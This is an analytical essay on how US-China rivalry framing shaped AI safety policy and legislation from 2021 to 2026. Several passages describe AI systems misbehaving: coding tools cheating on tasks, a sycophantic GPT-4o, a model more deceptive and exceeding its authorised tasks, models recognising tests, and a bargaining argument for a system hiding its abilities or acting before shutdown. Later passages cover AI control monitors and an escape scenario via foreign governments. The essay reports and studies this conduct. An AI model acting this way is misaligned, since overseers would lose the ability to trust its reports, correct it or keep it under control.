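California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Opponents included OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress. Some of them warned that the bill would help China, but they also said that it would drive companies out of California and that only Congress should regulate such risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

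The China argument seems to have been one of many in the fight over SB 1047, and probably not the decisive one. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In the meantime, DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled the best American ones, which should have made fear of China a bigger obstacle. But SB 53 placed much lighter requirements on companies, so its success does not show that SB 1047 would have become law without the China argument.

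The argument failed more clearly in the Senate in 2025. The House of Representatives had passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. Governors and state attorneys general of both parties objected, along with children's safety campaigners, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because a late compromise had collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted to remove it. But the warning about China had not been enough to keep a majority behind the ban when parents and state governments opposed it.

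The argument had a visible effect in May 2026. Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model because hackers could use it to attack critical infrastructure, and the White House had drafted an executive order in response. The order would have let companies show the government their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the plan as about as modest as a federal measure could be. Participation was voluntary, and the draft explicitly ruled out any compulsory licence.

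President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Trump said the United States was "leading China" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) also gives this reason.

That morning Trump had taken a call from David Sacks, who had been his AI adviser until March. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary review would turn into a licensing system in practice, that it would slow American companies and give China the lead, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. According to Kahn, Sacks had indicated only days before that he wouldn't oppose the plan. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both build advanced AI, also called. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation".

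Twelve days later, Trump signed a version of the order after all. The government would now have up to 30 days to examine a model, a third of the original period (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026; see also Fortune, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026).

The calls very likely caused the delay, since the ceremony was hours away and officials had spent weeks agreeing on the text. Complaints about speed may also explain the shorter review. It is much less clear that China was essential to either outcome. Someone who disliked regulation, or who owned an AI company, could have objected to a 90-day wait for purely domestic reasons. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that companies recently released six models in three months. At that pace, a company that submits to review loses ground to its American competitors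 long before it loses ground to China. The order also survived, in a shorter form, even though the president says that whoever wins AI wins.

National security concerns also led the same administration to stop Anthropic from giving more firms access to Mythos, according to press reports that Kahn cites. Officials who see AI as a source of national power may reject rules that slow it down, but they also have a reason to control a model that could damage their own country.

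### Rivalry between companies

Much of the best evidence of corner-cutting involves competition between American companies. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until 2024, collects examples in his essay for Kreps and colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a model.

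Brundage doubts that companies spend less time on testing because they have become better at it. If they had, he argues, they should also have been fixing more problems before release, and he sees little sign of this. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Anthropic's coding tool was among those that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. These examples are telling, but poor tests or honest mistakes can also lead to flawed products. Brundage can't compare these companies with similar ones that have no competitors, because none exist.

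GPT-4o is a more direct example. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of the original model into a single week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI launched it one day before Google's annual developer conference. No Chinese company was close to matching the model at the time, so competition with China is a poor explanation for the rush.

Rivalry between states has led governments to accept dangers in other fields. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without waiting for his order, although he worried that someone further down the chain of command might do something foolish. In AI, the clearest case is Pete Hegseth's order that the armed forces put speed ahead of alignment. However, the order covers only military systems, and companies make most of the decisions about how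 to train and test the leading models.

The formula of Armstrong and colleagues can be used to compare rivalry between states with rivalry between companies. When nobody knows any team's capability, safety depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Two states with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.5 (with *m* at 1). Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 choose the same level, because there are more of them, although they dislike losing to each other much less. Merging the American companies into one national project would reduce the number of teams, but if it also made China more hostile, part of the gain in safety would be lost.

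Competition doesn't always stop a company from holding back a model over safety concerns. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies at the time, and the president had just declared that America must stay ahead.

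This is evidence against the view that rivalry makes restraint impossible, though OpenAI gave up fairly little by holding the model back. It still had other advanced models to offer. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so the company may have lost few sales. And the decision came in a month of unusual public attention to the dangers of AI. A harder test would be a model that customers loved, that a competitor was about to match, and whose only known flaw was a danger nobody had yet experienced.

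The Mythos episode came closer to that test, and there competition weakened a precaution without removing it. Anthropic gave only a small group of partners access to its Mythos model. OpenAI soon had a model that was almost as capable, GPT-5.5, and Kahn reports that OpenAI also restricted access to it, but less tightly.

Company leaders have said they would like to slow down together. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists Google's leadership among the supporters. In the terms of the assurance game, these leaders were saying they preferred mutual restraint to a race. They could say so without giving anything up, but a government could have tested their statements by offering to enforce a common limit.

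Trump refused the next day. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he wanted to keep the American lead and thought that winning would itself help deal with the risks. Rivalry between states stood in the way of a remedy for rivalry between companies, and this may be the most important effect of state rivalry on safety. It could make AI development less safe even if competition with China never led an engineer to skip a test.

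But Trump also said that people were warning about "things that won't happen". Someone who believes that has little reason to slow down, with or without a foreign rival. His concern about China also did not rule out all coordination at home. On 2 October he turned down cooperation with Beijing but announced a voluntary accord on AI concerns with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

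## Which alignment concerns the framing raised and which it pushed aside

Rivalry can affect which dangers officials look for, as well as how much care developers take. Someone who sees AI as a contest with China has reason to worry about stolen models, AI-designed weapons and cyberattacks, all of which involve an enemy. Dangers that come from the AI system itself, or from one's own government, fit this view less well. Official texts from 2021 to 2026 follow this pattern only in part.

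### Five sets of texts side by side

The table compares the final report of the National Security Commission on AI (2021), the Bletchley Declaration (2023), the Biden administration's national security memorandum and its accompanying framework (2024), the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (2025), and the statements Washington and Beijing made about AI around their 2026 summits.

| Concern | 2021 commission | Bletchley | 2024 memorandum | 2025 Action Plan | 2026 US-China texts |
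|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Pledges by nuclear powers | Nothing | Rule for US agencies | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unreliable military AI | Two chapters | Nothing | Testing rules for agencies | Research programme | Human involvement, in Bessent's account only |
| Theft of AI models | Technology theft in general | Nothing | Model weights by name | Help with companies' security | Nothing |
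| Help with weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Tests before release | Tests of leading models | Xi's remarks on misuse |
| Racing itself | Warns against haste, wants to win | Nothing | Wants to lead | Wants to win | Nothing |
| Misaligned goals | As unreliability | By name | As "unintended behavior" | As unpredictability | Perhaps, in Xi's "human control" |
| Deception of evaluators | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
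| Systems used inside laboratories | Nothing | Nothing | One related test | Nothing | Nothing |
| Concentration of power at home | Chapter on civil liberties | Human rights in general | Limits on agencies | Computing for small firms | Nothing |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Over-trust in machines | Human oversight in general | Over-reliance by officials | Nothing | Nothing |
| Whose values AI should serve | Democratic, not authoritarian | "Human-centric" AI | Democratic values | "American values" | Nothing |

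AI help with weapons and cyberattacks is the only concern that appears in every column. It also led to some of the most specific instructions. The 2024 memorandum told the American AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before release, including whether they could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons.

None of the texts treats racing as a danger that governments should limit. NSCAI came closest in its January 2021 draft, where it borrowed a basketball coach's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry" and warned that haste could make the public lose confidence in AI. But it also argued that delay would leave Americans with outdated tools against a modern adversary.

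Misaligned goals rank higher among these concerns than expected. The governments at Bletchley named the problem, and the Action Plan proposed research that alignment researchers had wanted for years, even though the vice-president of the administration that issued it had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The plan acknowledged that nobody fully understands how leading models work and called for a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpreting and controlling them. The stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

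The question of whose values AI should serve also gets plenty of attention, but mostly in relation to opponents. The 2021 commissioners contrasted democratic values with Beijing's. The Action Plan called for the government to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. It also called for agencies to buy only models free of "ideological bias" and for a federal guide to AI risk to drop its references to diversity and climate change. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, not humanity's, and these texts give little reason to doubt that.

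Officials gave some attention to power at home. NSCAI's *The Final Report* includes a chapter on privacy and civil liberties, and the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* promises to protect both in national security work. A White House fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project adds that the country should not "rely exclusively on a small cohort of large firms". But these passages are mainly about surveillance, discrimination and market power, and give little attention to Amodei's worry that a few officials with capable machines might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

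The NSCAI commissioners came close to that worry in a 2021 footnote, where they observed that leaders might hand nuclear launch authority to a machine because they trusted it more than people to carry out the order. The commissioners treated this only as an obstacle to agreement with other nuclear powers, though it is also a reason to worry about the leaders.

The clearest gaps are AI systems deceiving their evaluators and the oversight of AI inside laboratories. In May 2024, before three of the five sets of texts appeared, ministers in Seoul had described systems that evade oversight through deception. The memorandum came closest to addressing laboratory use with a test of whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. Because the tests came before public release, a company could still use an untested model internally. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion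 to happen inside laboratories, so this gap may cover the most dangerous period.

The longer American texts omitted these two subjects even though they had more room for detail than a short declaration. The memorandum runs to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed two months after the Action Plan appeared, covers both subjects. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. California's legislators are not responsible for an army or foreign policy, which may have made these dangers easier to see. They were also writing rules for companies, while much of the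 memorandum was addressed to federal agencies.

### What the commission had heard

The commissioners had heard about misalignment before they wrote their 2021 report. In September 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley sent them a letter, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*, arguing that great-power competition "cannot be the sole focus" of American thinking about AI. The groups listed "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals" among the possible causes of failure in power grids and nuclear command systems. They also asked intelligence agencies to pay particular attention to AGI because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty".

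The commission recommended several things that the three groups had also requested, including human control of nuclear weapons, talks with rivals and better testing. Other people had asked for these too, so the letter may not be why the commission recommended them. In their January 2021 draft, the commissioners wrote that AGI breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", and they treated more general AI mainly as a research goal that the country should not shy away from.

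The race frame could explain this selection, but a simpler explanation is that many experts in 2020 also thought AGI was decades away, and a commission with a deadline might reasonably have put nearer problems first. The three groups gave misalignment a single clause in a letter that also covered pandemics and climate change. They may already have been selecting the concerns they guessed the commissioners would listen to.

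### Four ways a rivalry selects its dangers

Structural realism treats states as the main actors. When a foreign government is behind a theft or cyberattack, officials can try to deter or bargain with that government. If an AI system escapes control, they have nobody to threaten. Realists traditionally separated the "high" politics of security and survival from the "low" politics of trade and technical cooperation. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, notes that Waltz thought the distinction misplaced, and follows the political scientist Tom Casier in arguing that it depends on how leaders talk about an issue. Loss of control, for example, could threaten every state's survival, which should make it high politics, but governments have left most of the work on it to technical institutes.

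A concern for relative gains can also make a shared disaster look smaller. Suppose officials count half of a rival's losses as a gain for their own country, and half of its gains as a loss. An AI accident that does 100 units of damage to each country then counts as a loss of only 50. A theft that does 40 units of damage to their own country and gives the rival 30 units of benefit counts as a loss of 55. Officials would therefore rank the theft as worse, although it does less than half as much damage to their own country. This discount should not apply to extinction, which would leave no state with a relative position to protect.

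Misalignment also tends to become a reliability problem under this framing. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* describes AI that gives false alarms, misses real threats or breaks down in unfamiliar conditions. The commissioners recommended more testing and asked how much confidence in a machine was enough. That approach suits a system that mistakes a bus for a tank, but it is less useful for one that behaves well only while people are testing it.

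Some alignment researchers have deliberately adopted the security vocabulary. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), argues that models in national security work should meet standards of "reliability" and "governability", terms from the Pentagon's existing AI principles. But Apollo also warns that failing to find scheming does not prove there is none, so evaluators must check whether the safeguards would hold if the model were misaligned, which ordinary reliability testing leaves out.

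Finally, rules are easier to write for things officials can count or locate. Chips come from a few factories, a model's weights are a file somebody can lock away, and a specific person gives a launch order. A gradual loss of human influence has no single event for a rule to target. If a ministry lets AI draft its options this year, rank them next year and choose among them the year after, each step may look sensible and break no rule.

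The shift from misalignment to reliability is the best supported of the four, because it is visible in the commission's own chapter. The claim that officials gave less weight to shared harm is the most speculative, since they would be unlikely to write it down. The preference for things that can be counted is not unique to realism, as a health ministry would probably share it.

### From safety institutes to security

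Both governments that had founded AI safety institutes in 2023 later dropped "safety" from the institutes' names. The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change to AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. He added a team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to examine foreign models for security flaws and hostile influence.

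The British institute continued its work on loss of control, and in July 2025 it and several partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The framing most clearly pushed aside work on discrimination and other harms to individuals.

The American change threatened alignment work more, because nobody can demonstrate a catastrophic loss of control before it happens. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that they were easier to hijack than American ones and repeated more of the Communist Party's claims. The evaluation was useful to buyers, but it compared American models with a rival's. However, the Action Plan had also given the centre a part in DARPA's research on control, so its work is broader than its new name suggests.

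The word "safety" also means different things in different countries. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied official AI texts from the European Union, the United States and China, mostly from 2023 to 2025. They recorded which words appeared together within a sliding 15-word window. A pair of words scores 0 if they appear together no more often than chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together.

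| Texts | Words most closely linked to "safety" | Strength of the closest link |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health, security | 0.52 |
| United States | Robustness, reliability | 0.38 |
| China | Stability, evaluation | 0.24 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that European officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system to optimise, and Chinese officials as infrastructure to keep stable. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so when Xi calls for cooperation on AI safety risks, he may mean threats to social order as well as loss of control.

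The closest American link, between "safety" and "robustness", is weak evidence because it probably comes from one sentence. "Robustness" appeared in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contained "safety", and a single use of a word falls into 15 windows if the window moves one word at a time. By the same calculation, the European texts used "health" about 65 times and the Chinese texts used "stability" about nine times. The American link between "safety" and "harm" is looser, at 0.18, but more reliable because it rests on more than forty uses of "harm".

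Guo and Zhang also argue that their findings undermine realist accounts of AI governance, because states that regulate different things cannot be competing over the same one. That does not follow, since Washington and Beijing can define safety differently and still compete for the same chips. The findings are more of a problem for diplomats, who could agree on the wording of an AI safety text and later discover that they had promised different things.

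### "Safety Co-Option"

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute complain instead that talk of an arms race has lowered the standard of safety that AI must meet. They blame many of the people who work on "AI safety" as well as the industry.

Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr helped found the study of technological risk during the Cold War, when the United States was in a real arms race. He proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths per million people each year, roughly the risk of ordinary life. In his view, engineers in a democracy estimate the risk, and the public and its representatives decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both and use competition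 with China as an excuse.

They give the example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Traditionally, the developer has to show that the system meets a target somebody else has set. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework also uses the safety case to set the target. JD Vance said at Paris that reliable power plants, not hand-wringing about safety, would win the AI future. They point out that this is ironic, since power plants are reliable because engineers worried about safety.

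Their evidence is mostly policy documents and company frameworks, which show how standards have changed on paper more clearly than they show that rivalry caused the change. Pete Hegseth's later order to put speed ahead of alignment is a stronger example than most of theirs. They also overstate the agreement among people who worry about existential risk. Their criticism applies to Aschenbrenner, who wants to race because of the danger, but not to Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing for the same reason.

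They are also too quick to dismiss alignment as speculation about what a system intends. Under the strictest of the engineering standards they describe, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 uses. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, an evaluator would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but leading models can often tell when they are being tested. A model might therefore pass all 30,000 tests because it recognised them, and then behave differently in use. Traditional safety engineering needs alignment research to deal with this problem, and alignment researchers could learn from the engineers to state how much risk is acceptable and who agreed to it.

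### What the security frame won

The security frame also brought funding for AI safety and access to powerful agencies. The 2024 memorandum connected the American AI Safety Institute with intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Energy, which know far more about hacking and nuclear weapons than a small technical office does. The Future of Life Institute, which had warned the 2021 commission against an exclusive focus on competition, called the memorandum "progress" in its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), though it wanted compulsory rules. DARPA's control research also came out of a plan for winning a race, and it is hard to imagine that administration funding the work for humanity's benefit.

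Model security may be the clearest gain from the realist framing. Officials wanted to keep China from obtaining model weights, but some of the same protections help contain a misaligned model and preserve the lead of a company that pauses development. These protections don't make a model's goals safer, but alignment researchers would have had trouble getting them on their own.

Some security specialists took loss of control seriously long before the current race. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, used the phrase "loss of control" in the subtitle of a 2018 report on military technology. The three groups that wrote to the commission quoted his expectation that such complex technologies would produce "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage", whichever country was ahead.

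In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. They list "wonder weapons" that would give one side a sudden advantage, broader shifts in national power, non-experts who could build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency, and instability as countries pursue AGI. The entities with agency are the alignment problem, and the instability is the danger of racing. Mitre and Predd warned that a policy aimed at one problem could make another worse. For example, rushing to get a wonder weapon first could increase the instability.

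Their list is good evidence that a security framework can include misalignment. But it does not rank misalignment above the other four concerns, and a government could spend its whole budget on those. Listing loss of control is also much easier than accepting a delay because of it.

### Realist reasoning inside alignment theory

Alignment theorists have long reasoned about power much as realists do. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument about power-seeking AI in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it in *Superintelligence*. Waltz had made a similar argument about states in 1979, claiming only that they must survive to pursue whatever else they want, not that they love power. Rendall and colleagues also describe a selection process in which states that do not put power first lose influence to those that do, so the most capable AI is likely to serve governments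 seeking more power.

Realists have said surprisingly little about misaligned AI. Rendall and colleagues find that international relations scholars have focused "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI, which has no broad goals to pursue.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein has developed the comparison furthest. His paper *Will AI and humanity go to war?* applies standard theories of war to human-level AI, and Rendall and colleagues cite it for the security dilemma between people and machines. War is destructive, so two rational sides should usually prefer a bargain that reflects their relative strength. James Fearon argued in 1995 that they may still fight if they misjudge each other's strength or cannot trust each other to keep the bargain. Goldstein expects both problems to be severe between people and AI, because AI's abilities are hard for people to measure and may grow very fast.

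An example with invented numbers shows why fast growth in an AI system's power matters. Suppose people and the system contest resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If people have an 80 per cent chance of winning today, fighting is worth 70 to them and 10 to the system, so an 80-20 split would be better for both. But suppose the system's chance of winning will rise to 70 per cent next year. It will then accept no less than 60, leaving people with at most 40. Because it cannot credibly promise today not to ask for more later, people do better to fight now by shutting it down. A system that expects this has a reason to hide its abilities or to act first.

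Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI's abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and a role for AI systems in democratic institutions. The first two are close to ordinary arms control, but the third goes beyond what Schelling would have expected.

The comparison is weakest at the start of the relationship. Developers begin with authority over their models, so people and AI do not begin in anarchy. Developers can retrain a model, study its internal workings, restore an earlier version or switch it off, while the United States can do none of these things to China. While this authority lasts, people do not need to bargain with a model. If it fails, anarchy may not last long either, because a superintelligence that escaped control could, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "itself become the hierarch", too powerful for people to balance against.

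Realists can assume that states, shaped by their history, want to survive. AI systems have no comparable history, and one trained to finish a task and stop might not resist being switched off. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The dispute between defensive and offensive realists also applies to AI. A system with a modest goal might stop once it had enough resources, as Waltz would advise, while one with an unlimited goal would always have a use for more. Developers can try to train the first kind, but diplomats have no such influence over a rival's ambitions. It is also unclear what counts as a single actor when one model can run as thousands of copies, which might cooperate far more easily than states do.

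One realist habit that carries over well to AI is planning around what a rival can do instead of what it seems to want. In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research, an American non-profit, proposed a similar approach called AI control. They assume that a model may be working against them and ask whether their safeguards would still hold. In their experiments, a weaker but trusted model looked for hidden flaws in code written by a stronger, untrusted one, and passed the most suspicious code to people. This approach does not require anyone to know the model's intentions, but it does not align the model, and it may stop working once a model is much more capable than its monitors.

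A misaligned system could also exploit the rivalry between states. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that it might send copies of itself to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", promising to help them dominate the world. A government falling behind in an AI race would have the strongest reason to accept, because it would see the offer as a way to catch up. But accepting would help the system escape everyone's control, including that government's.
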